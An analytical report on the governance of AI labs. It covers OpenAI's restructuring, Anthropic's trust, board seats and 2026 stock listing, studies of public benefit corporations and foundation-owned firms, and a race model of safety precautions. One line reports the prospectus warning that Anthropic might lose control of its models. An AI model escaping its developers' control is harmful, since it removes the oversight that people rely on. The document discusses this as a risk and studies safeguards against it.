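It is only partly convincing for the 2025 restructuring. Investors were demanding change. In March 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could halve the amount if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI also had enormous computing bills. In the restructuring, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide them.

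But OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general made OpenAI preserve much of it. Investors did not withdraw, and OpenAI finished the restructuring. A year later, it was seeking money at two and a half times the earlier valuation. This is good evidence that OpenAI had not needed to give up as much nonprofit control as it first proposed. It does not prove that OpenAI could have kept the profit caps, since the attorneys general allowed it to remove them and nobody tested whether investors would have accepted keeping them.

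The critics also question how much money OpenAI needed. OpenAI set up its commercial arm in 2019 to pay for the mission, but Not For Private Gain argues that commercial success has since become an end in itself. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter, but its certificate of incorporation does not include this promise, so the critics doubt that the promise is legally binding. Investors considering shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion presumably do not expect OpenAI to keep it.

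## Anthropic's trust, legal form and stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public before OpenAI could, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its founders had already arranged for the buyers to have very little power. A trust whose members own no stake in Anthropic chooses most of the directors, and the seven co-founders, who each own a very large stake, effectively choose the rest. How well this arrangement protects the founding purpose depends mainly on what would happen if the trustees and the founders disagreed.

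Anthropic is also a PBC, so its directors must weigh its public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Gadinis thinks Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they considered him the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could have weighed that concern against the price.

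They could also have sold anyway. Anthropic's directors have the same freedom in safety decisions, so they may lawfully count lost revenue as a reason to release a model. Two attorneys general required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in such decisions. Anthropic therefore depends more than OpenAI on having directors who want to put safety first.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to choose such directors. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it exists to pursue an aim rather than to look after property for particular people. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would hold a special class of stock, Class T, and use it to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trust now has a single Class T share, which pays nothing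 and which the trustees cannot sell.

The trust has five places. In late October 2026 four people held them, according to TechCrunch:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, works in global health and was a managing director of GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- Richard Fontaine is a national security expert.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had joined only that month, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

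Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. They hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment, so a trustee who voted for an expensive delay would not lose money on shares. The company says it designed the trustees' arrangements to minimize their exposure to its financial performance. The trustees also do not sit on the company's board, which makes them more independent of its managers than the directors of OpenAI's foundation, most of whom also oversee the business.

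It is less clear that the trustees know enough about AI. Anthropic says the trust's expertise includes AI safety, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If they had to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, the trustees would probably rely on evidence from the people who built it.

The trustees also could not stop the release themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and before the listing they had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Their only other power is to choose and remove directors.

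### How the seven board seats work

News reports differ on how many directors the trust chooses. NPR and *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, put the number at four of seven. Ortutay puts it at three and adds that the trust nominates a seventh director but cannot appoint that person alone.

Two days before trading began, the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), stated that the Class T directors would be a majority of the board, so four of the seven seats do belong to the trust. But it also said that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them. According to TechCrunch, the exception is that one of the four is a "designated" director, and the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat.

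| Seats | Who fills them | Who can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three Class T seats | The trustees | Nobody, while the trust exists |
| One designated Class T seat | The trustees, with the nominating committee's consent | The committee, which can send the choice to a vote of employees |
| Three other seats | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands | Nobody, while most of the founders agree |

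The same procedure applies if the trustees want to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that one shareholder or group controls. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control the committee.

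The founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from another special share, Class F, which belongs to a company they own together. The percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the share's votes, so while all seven remain, four of them can determine the result of a shareholder vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

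Anthropic justified this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a draft prospectus quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That may be true, but it is the founders' assessment of themselves.

The listing weakened investors' formal position. Until then, holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture capital firms usually buy, could elect one director. They had chosen Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Razavi's seat now depends on a general shareholder vote, which the founders can win by themselves. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold the other two shareholder seats.

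The trust's directors are Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps resigned from its fourth seat in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in late October.

### Counting the votes in a dispute

Directors have a duty to use their own judgment, and nobody can dictate how they vote. For a rough count, though, we can assume that each one sides with whoever chose them.

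If the founders and the trustees both want to delay a model for six months, investors can do very little to stop them. All seven directors would support the delay, and even if every other shareholder voted against the founders' candidates at the next annual meeting, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The structure works best at protecting this kind of decision, but it equally protects a decision by the founders and trustees to release a model too early.

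The more difficult case is one where the trustees want the delay and the founders want to release the model. The trust's three freely chosen directors vote for delay and the three shareholder directors vote against, so the outcome depends on the seventh seat:

1. **The designated director sides with the trustees.** The board votes four to three for delay. The same majority could also dismiss the chief executive if he refused to carry out the decision.
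2. **The designated director sides with the founders.** The vote is four to three against delay. Replacing their other three directors would not help the trustees. They would have to remove the designated director, and if the nominating committee refused to consent, they would have to win a vote of employees.
3. **The seat is empty.** The board splits three to three. Managers can go ahead with a release unless a majority of directors stops them, so a tie favors the founders who run the company. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could also break ties.

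The trustees left a board seat empty for at least five months in 2026, although they were entitled to nominate someone who might have given them a majority. Nothing suggests that the vacancy changed any decision, but a trust created to check the company should not leave such a seat empty for that long.

Cautious founders could delay a release more easily than cautious trustees could. As managers, the founders could keep testing the model, and impatient trustees would need four directors to order its release.

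The trust has four of the seven seats, but in a dispute with the founders it can count on only three. Employees could decide such a dispute by voting on the designated director, using a class of stock that carries no financial rights. Their opinions therefore matter more at Anthropic than in an ordinary company, where staff have no say over the board. Gadinis concluded that the trust can hold Anthropic to account only to a limited extent, because its trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of directors.

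### How the founders could dissolve the trust

The founders can also abolish the trust, but according to NPR, this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

The first condition is a serious obstacle because a single co-founder who thought the trustees were right could save the trust by refusing. The second condition may add little. If the founders' 50.1% counts toward the majority, seven founders who agree have already met it. Otherwise, they would need support from other shareholders, including employees, who own a lot of the company.

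Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR how this might happen. Trustees and founders could disagree about whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. The founders and employees could then "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Winning the vote over the designated director would be enough, so they would not need to dissolve the trust. But the possibility of dissolution might discourage trustees from starting a fight they expected to lose.

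Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, ordinary shareholders would decide the three board seats that the founders now control. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover attempt. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trustees would face investors who mostly want a return, without founders who could outvote those investors.

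### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic had told investors to expect a price between $70 and $78 a share. The final price was $83, and the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). NPR reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion and that a separate private sale raised another $26 billion. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion after fees. That is more than the two sums combined, so its estimate probably includes share sales that NPR left out.

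Buyers paid more than the expected price for shares that gave them almost no control. This is some evidence against OpenAI's argument that investors wanted a simpler structure, because Anthropic raised far more than OpenAI was seeking while keeping a trust that can choose most of the board. But investors have long accepted founders' control at successful technology companies, and they may have thought the trust was harmless because the founders could probably resist it.

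The prospectus contains unusual warnings for a company selling shares. Anthropic told investors that it might lose control of its models, and that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Such warnings also protect the company, because investors who lose money after a disaster will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

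Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which comes to more than $50 billion at a valuation above $1 trillion. The founders each hold a stake worth over $20 billion and have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. If they keep this promise, they will personally gain much less from a higher share price. They may still want the price to rise, because they would have more to donate and the public benefit fund would grow.

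A shareholder can give shares away and still control how they are voted. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts that give Dario Amodei permanent control over how two charities vote their Anthropic shares.

Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" until it was confident that they were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure.

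This sounds like a promise to slow down alone if necessary. Mowshowitz, however, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would accept most other parts of "pacing" only if the whole industry joined in. He also found that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Investors could reasonably believe either the speech or the business plan, but Anthropic might not be able to follow both in a close race.

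### What the public learned from the listing

For three years, outsiders had asked to see the rules of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. As late as October 7, 2026, loops was asking for the trust agreement. Anthropic published it on October 26 with 32 other exhibits, because it wanted to sell shares. This is good evidence that a listing makes a company disclose more, but it does little to show that Anthropic would do so unprompted.

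Gadinis thinks this openness could be as powerful as the formal controls. A listed company has to publish its finances regularly, and it also answers investors' questions because it wants their trust. But investors will mostly ask about what affects their returns. An accident that could bankrupt the company matters to them, but their financial loss is the same whether or not it also kills a million people.

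Anthropic's account of its mission is harder to check than its finances. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company under five headings, including whether "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The company chose the headings and wrote the assessment, and the trustees added a commentary at the end. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

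The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over neglect of Anthropic's purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private PBC need at least 2% of its shares to bring such a case, and 2% of Anthropic is worth more than $20 billion. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on the second day of trading. A wealthy critic or a small fund could afford that. The case would still be difficult to win, because the law lets directors decide how to balance the purpose against other interests.

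### Whether a share price punishes delay

Amodei argued that the listing strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve to do the right thing. A company with plenty of cash can afford to wait longer before releasing a model. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If delaying a model cost it a tenth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose $1.7 billion, a small fraction of what it had just raised.

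Anthropic had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz reported that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Adding the $117 billion gives about $248 billion, a little over a quarter of those commitments. Revenue at the third quarter's rate would take about 13 years to cover the full $895.4 billion. The bills will arrive over many years, but Anthropic can pay them only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps finding new investors.

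If Anthropic makes a cautious decision that hurts its profits, such as a delay, Tallarita expects its share price to fall and investors to put pressure on the company. Investors cannot vote out the board, but a 5% fall would take more than $1 billion off each founder's stake on paper, reduce employees' wealth, and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling more shares. The people who made the decision would therefore become much poorer because of it, at least on paper. Kreps told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

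Contracts with suppliers created much of the pressure before the listing. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so a delay that reduced sales could also reduce the money available. Most of these partners hold non-voting shares, but they can still influence Anthropic if they can withhold money. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, so outsiders still cannot calculate what a delay would cost.

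The listing may even have loosened this constraint slightly. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and in exchange the amount Anthropic could request under their financing agreement fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore received cash immediately in place of funding that depended on conditions.

On balance, the structure protects Anthropic well from shareholders who want to overrule a cautious board. It does much less to guard against the founders' and employees' own financial interest in speed, and they are the people most able to overrule the trust. The extra cash helps with a delay of a few months, but computing bills would make a delay of a year or more hard to sustain, whoever controlled the board.

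### Powers that nobody has used in a dispute

Kreps said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trustees have appointed several directors without any public disagreement. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director, or of the directors they appointed outvoting the founders.

Anthropic created the founders' special share and the employees' voting stock for the listing, so neither has a track record yet. The nominating committee has not publicly refused a designated director, employees have not had to choose between the trustees and the founders, and nobody has tried to dissolve the trust. It is therefore impossible to know how effective the trustees' legal rights would be against determined founders. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they had four of six votes and still lost within days, whereas Anthropic's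 trustees could be sure of only three of seven.

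## What became of founding purposes in other companies

Most of the AI labs' arrangements are too new to have a track record, but thousands of other companies have written a purpose into their charters or given control to a foundation. Researchers have mainly studied these companies' financial performance, which matters because a purpose rarely survives bankruptcy. But a company can also prosper after abandoning its purpose.

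### Whether a public purpose scares off investors

Even counting public benefit corporations is hard. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations, as the form is generally called, in the records of 13 American jurisdictions. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing with the state.

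Start-ups organized as public benefit corporations (PBCs) have raised venture capital more often than ordinary start-ups, even though their directors may sacrifice profit. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) covers every PBC registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, more than 6,000 companies. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, against 5.6% of ordinary companies. Some of that gap came from companies that became PBCs later. Leaving those out and comparing companies founded in the same year shrinks the gap from 5.6 percentage points to 2.9, which is still large. Venture investors' PBC deals were also at least as likely as their other deals to end in a stock market listing or a profitable sale.

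The timing of conversions to public benefit corporation (PBC) status suggests that investors do not merely tolerate a form chosen by the founders of the best start-ups. Of 372 companies that both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first investment or later, when investors could usually have blocked the change.

The study also found that this money depends on investors' preferences. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they raised a fund with social aims. After some states told public pension funds to consider only financial returns, the PBC share of venture deals in those states fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. A company that relies on sympathetic investors may therefore lose them for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

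*The Future or Fancy?*, an earlier study by Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, concluded that PBC status might be a secondary consideration for venture investors. It predicted that in the medium term their money would stay in small, young PBCs. OpenAI and Anthropic soon made that forecast outdated. By June 2026, investors valued the two companies at more than $1.8 trillion combined.

*Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed companies that registered in California in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18 of 99 benefit corporations (18%) were still active, compared with 34 of 138 ordinary corporations (25%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few companies the study could easily have missed a real disadvantage of ten percentage points or more.

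Staples and Sharma excluded older companies that had converted. They also avoided a common substitute in this research, the "B Corp" label, which a nonprofit awards to companies that pass its assessment. Certification takes money and effort, so the companies that get it are probably stronger than average to begin with.

None of these studies measured whether the surviving companies kept their purpose. Delaware requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but the company doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it. A PBC that quietly stopped pursuing its purpose in 2018 would still count as a success in the data if it was acquired in 2020.

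### Listed companies and the case of Allbirds

Listed companies have to publish their charters, so their promises are easier to see. Only one public benefit corporation (PBC), the education company Laureate, was listed before 2020, according to Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?*. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found 19 that were or had been listed, excluding shell companies that exist only to merge with another business. He compared each one's charter with those of 20 ordinary companies of similar size, looking for terms that would make the purpose harder to abandon, such as protection for directors against shareholder pressure.

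Some PBC charters had several such terms and some had none. Companies whose law firms had more experience with PBCs tended to include more of these terms, so some weak charters may reflect inexperienced lawyers more than insincere founders. Dammann's study covers what companies wrote down, not what they did under pressure. It also predates the listing of Anthropic, whose trust provides much stronger protection than the PBC form alone.

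The shoe company Allbirds shows how quickly a weakly protected purpose can be abandoned. It made shoes from wool and other natural materials, became a PBC in 2016 with environmental conservation as its public benefit, and listed its shares in 2021. In April 2026 it announced that it had secured $50 million to become an AI computing provider, although it had no experience in the field (Fortune, 2026). It also asked shareholders to remove the environmental purpose from its charter.

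Shareholders approved the change on June 3, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Since 2020, Delaware has let a PBC give up its status by a simple majority vote, unless its charter requires more. Later that month Allbirds reported that it had sold the shoe business for $40.7 million in cash. The buyer is not a PBC, and a commentator quoted in Lineapelle's *We wanted to be supergreen* pointed out that nothing in its legal structure therefore obliges it to continue the environmental mission.

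Allbirds' directors recommended the deal because the shoe business was making losses it could not sustain, according to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*. The stock market was therefore not the only cause. A stricter voting rule might have kept conservation in the charter, but it would not have made the shoes profitable. Lineapelle contrasts Allbirds with the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, which never took venture capital or listed its shares and has kept its environmental purpose. Patagonia has also sold clothes profitably for decades, so its founder never had to choose between that purpose and the company's survival.

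Other listed public benefit corporations (PBCs) have had less eventful histories. Ortutay notes that Veeva Systems, a software company, had been publicly traded for eight years when it became a PBC in 2021. Companies therefore do not always move away from a public purpose after they list.

### The first lawsuit over PBC directors' duties

Delaware's courts first ruled on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) in July 2026, 13 years after the state created the form. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered to help in return for the option to turn their loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Using the option would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

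A committee of independent directors approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had demanded a vote on it, according to Reed Smith, a law firm, but the committee went ahead without one. Holders of about 30% then sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this rule cannot apply to a public benefit corporation (PBC), because its directors must also weigh the public purpose and other people's interests. The court dismissed the case under a section of the PBC law that protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision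 Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

The shareholders never alleged that the directors had neglected MPower's students or its purpose. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) stresses that the directors won because nobody had accused them of failing to balance the three interests, and that the court did not find that they had balanced them well. So the first important use of the law was to defend directors against shareholders who wanted more money. That defense is equally useful to a board that wants to put its purpose first and to one that has simply made a poor deal.

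Lawsuits of the other kind are likely to be rare. According to Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022), only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and PBC directors owe no legal duties to anyone else. A student whom MPower turned away could not sue to enforce the purpose, and the shareholders who can sue mostly bought their shares to make money.

### How foundation ownership works

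Northern European founders have long used a stronger arrangement, in which they irrevocably give a controlling block of shares to a foundation that has no owners. The foundation's directors must follow its charter, which usually requires them to preserve the company and spend its dividends on a cause such as research. The directors typically choose their own successors. The foundation often holds shares with extra votes, so the company can sell ordinary shares to investors without the foundation losing control.

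Unlike PBCs, the foundations in Denmark are supervised by a government agency. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), the agency must approve changes to a charter and any extraordinary decision that might endanger the foundation's purpose. It can also replace a foundation's board, though it rarely does. It cannot interfere in ordinary business decisions.

About 400 Danish foundations own companies, Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports. Thomsen estimates that these companies employ only about 5% of Danish workers but do half of the country's corporate and other research. Economists would expect them to perform badly, since nobody at the top gets rich from higher profits and nobody can take them over. The Danish studies that Thomsen reviews mostly found otherwise:

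| Companies studied | How foundation-owned companies compared |
|---|---|
| A sample of the 300 largest non-financial Danish companies, 1982–92 | Similar profitability and growth, steadier earnings |
| 171 companies listed in Copenhagen, 1996–99, of which foundations controlled 20 | Similar profitability, share returns and market value |
| Danish and Swedish foundation-owned companies against listed Nordic ones, 2003–9 | More profitable if listed, less profitable if unlisted; slower growth in both groups |
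| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Less profitable and slower-growing overall, but the large ones were more profitable than other large companies |

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found in Danish data that foundation-owned companies also survive longer, carry less debt and replace their managers less often. But Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany performed slightly worse financially than similar companies.

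It is hard to tell how much of this the foundations caused. Founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already doing well, and ownership rarely changes afterwards, so researchers cannot compare the same company before and after a change. The purpose is also unusually easy to keep, because a foundation that mainly aims to preserve the company will seldom have to choose between that aim and a sound business. A lab founded for safety, by contrast, may have to hold back the product that brings in its revenue.

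### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

Novo Nordisk is a useful comparison with Genentech, because Genentech's technology threatened its main product, insulin. The company grew out of two Danish insulin makers. The physiologist August Krogh helped found Nordisk in 1923, after he returned from Toronto, where researchers had recently discovered insulin, with permission to make it. Harald and Thorvald Pedersen, brothers who had left Nordisk, started Novo two years later. Foundations came to control both firms, which merged in 1989.

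For decades both extracted insulin from animals. In 1982, when Eli Lilly began selling the human insulin that Genentech had developed, Novo brought out its own version, using an enzyme to replace the one amino acid that distinguishes pig insulin from human insulin. By 1987 it was making human insulin in genetically engineered yeast. Foundation control did not stop Novo from adapting, but Lilly, a conventional listed company, prospered too, so foundation control can't explain much of Novo's success.

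The Novo Nordisk Foundation now owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. By 2025 the company had been losing market share to Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half. That year the foundation used its votes to change the company's board faster and more thoroughly than the board itself had proposed. The chair and six other directors left over the disagreement, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company as well.

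Novo Nordisk's foundation won an open fight with the people running the company, which OpenAI's nonprofit board failed to do in 2023. But the foundation was fighting to make the company more competitive. Investors worried about its methods but, like the foundation, wanted the share price to recover, and no rival was offering to hire all the employees. The episode is good evidence that a foundation's votes give it real power over a company, but not that it would use that power to give up sales.

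### Genentech under Roche

Genentech had no foundation, and its founders aimed to sell useful products, a goal that any company that bought it would share. Its scientists instead feared losing the way they worked. Genentech let them publish their results and spend some of their time on questions they chose, which helped it hire people who might otherwise have stayed at universities.

By 1990 Genentech needed money, partly because its heart-attack drug had sold less than it had hoped. The Swiss drug maker Roche paid about $2.1 billion for 60% of the company. Most of that went to Genentech's shareholders, but nearly $500 million went to the company to spend on research. Roche left Genentech's management in California, and other investors kept a minority of the shares. In 1995 Arthur Levinson, a Genentech scientist, became chief executive. The cancer drugs Rituxan, Herceptin and Avastin reached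 the market between 1997 and 2004 and made Genentech one of the most successful drug companies in the world.

In 2009 Roche bought the rest of Genentech for $46.8 billion and merged much of the two companies' manufacturing and sales. It kept Genentech's research and early development as a separate unit that had its own leader and chose its own projects, but some senior people still left.

A good owner can preserve a research culture for decades without having promised to put anything ahead of profit. Roche could be patient because its founding family has long held a dominant share of the votes, so it faced less pressure for quick returns than most buyers would. It also had a commercial reason to leave the scientists alone, since their freedom was producing drugs it could sell around the world. Google had a similar reason to give DeepMind's researchers freedom after 2014, and for the most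 part it did. But it refused to give up control of the technology, because doing so would have protected the public but earned Google nothing.

### Which of these conditions an AI lab can meet

The companies that kept their founding purpose had some combination of secure voting control, funding that didn't require quick returns, and customers who paid for the purpose itself. These are only associations, drawn partly from a few well-known companies, but they suggest where an AI lab's founding purpose is most vulnerable.

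Voting control is the easiest to arrange, because lawyers can write it into a charter. Anthropic has done this to some extent through its trust, and OpenAI through its foundation, though neither body is as secure as a Danish foundation that holds most of the votes and has a state supervisor. DeepMind cannot do it without Google's consent.

Thomsen adds that a foundation is more likely to have interests of its own, and to act on them, when its directors are not the same people who run the company. That favors Anthropic's separate trustees over OpenAI's largely overlapping boards.

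Patient investors are much harder to find. Danish foundation-owned companies stay independent by borrowing little and, in several of the samples, growing slowly. An AI lab that did this would soon fall behind the frontier. Anthropic has committed to buying far more computing power than its past profits could pay for. Thomsen reports that large investors in Denmark began to refuse new shares with reduced voting rights. Anthropic's investors accepted such shares in 2026, but they were competing to buy into one of the fastest-growing companies in history. If its growth slowed and it still needed their money, they could ask for more control in return, much as MPower's lenders did.

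Customers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank will pay more for a model that follows instructions and keeps its data private. But a person who buys insulin gets nearly all the benefit of it, while a customer who pays a lab to delay a dangerous model gets only a tiny part of the benefit, because the danger falls on everyone. Allbirds had the same difficulty, since a cleaner environment benefits people who buy other shoes just as much. It still had shoes to sell its customers, though, whereas a lab that holds back a model has nothing to sell them.

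## How competition changes a lab's safety commitments

A lab that holds back an AI model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this pressure affects precautions. AI labs have since published safety promises and rewritten several of them, so the mathematical model can be checked against their conduct.

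### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds safe AI, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

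Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the trailing team has to choose a level just below s − D.
2. If the trailing team does this, it wins and can expect a payoff of just under s − D.
3. If it holds back, the leader wins and the AI is safe with probability s. The trailing team can then expect s(1 − e).
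4. Overtaking pays only if s − D is more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the trailing team could expect a payoff of 0.3 from holding back but almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With enmity of 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

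Both teams do badly in the first case. If the leader could take full precautions and still win, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the trailing team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But once the leader took full precautions, the trailing team could get almost 0.8 by overtaking it. An agreement would help both only if something stopped the trailing team from breaking it.

The paper also gives formulas for the overall chance of disaster when teams' capabilities vary at random. The table uses the formula for teams that know each other's capabilities, where each capability is between 0 and 1.

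| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| Five | 83% | 67% | 39% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. This counts against the founders' argument for building the technology they feared, since each careful group that starts a lab adds a team.

If two teams with enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, the model's chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because neither knows that the race is close. Frontier AI labs publish test scores for their models, so they are nearer to the more dangerous case, in which teams know each other's capabilities. However, the paper also points out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement would need.

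### Whether safety-minded founders have low enmity

A founder who wanted only to avoid catastrophe and did not mind who built safe AI would have an enmity close to 0. In the model, a race between such founders does no harm, because even a small lead is enough for the leader to take full precautions.

The founders of the AI labs do not fit this description very well. Musk's fear of DeepMind was partly about who would control an AI that worked, which is what enmity measures. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may be right, but a lab that believes this has a strong reason not to fall behind. Money has a similar effect, because founders with stakes worth billions of dollars would lose most of that wealth if a rival won, even if it did so safely.

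Distrust can lead to the same result without any enmity. Suppose the trailing team doesn't mind who wins but thinks the leader's precautions are only half as effective as they look. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s/2, the same as for a team with enmity of 0.5, so it overtakes in the same circumstances. Many people founded or joined AI labs because they did not trust the people already in the lead. Sincere concern for safety can therefore make a lab race harder if it also distrusts other labs' commitment to safety.

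### What the model leaves out

The paper lists several refinements that its model leaves out. Teams could be unsure of one another's capabilities, dislike some rivals more than others, or adjust their precautions gradually as the race goes on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that the model assumes a disaster would affect every firm equally. The model also has a single winner, whereas several AI labs have been selling competing AI systems for years.

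The model also leaves out customers, employees and governments, any of which can penalize carelessness. In the late 1970s, Genentech's partners and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard were both trying to get bacteria to make insulin. The NIH Guidelines set minimum precautions for both groups. The rules were lighter for synthetic genes, which the NIH considered less hazardous, so Genentech's partners could use them without losing speed. Rules like the NIH's set a minimum for s, which the teams in the model cannot do for themselves.

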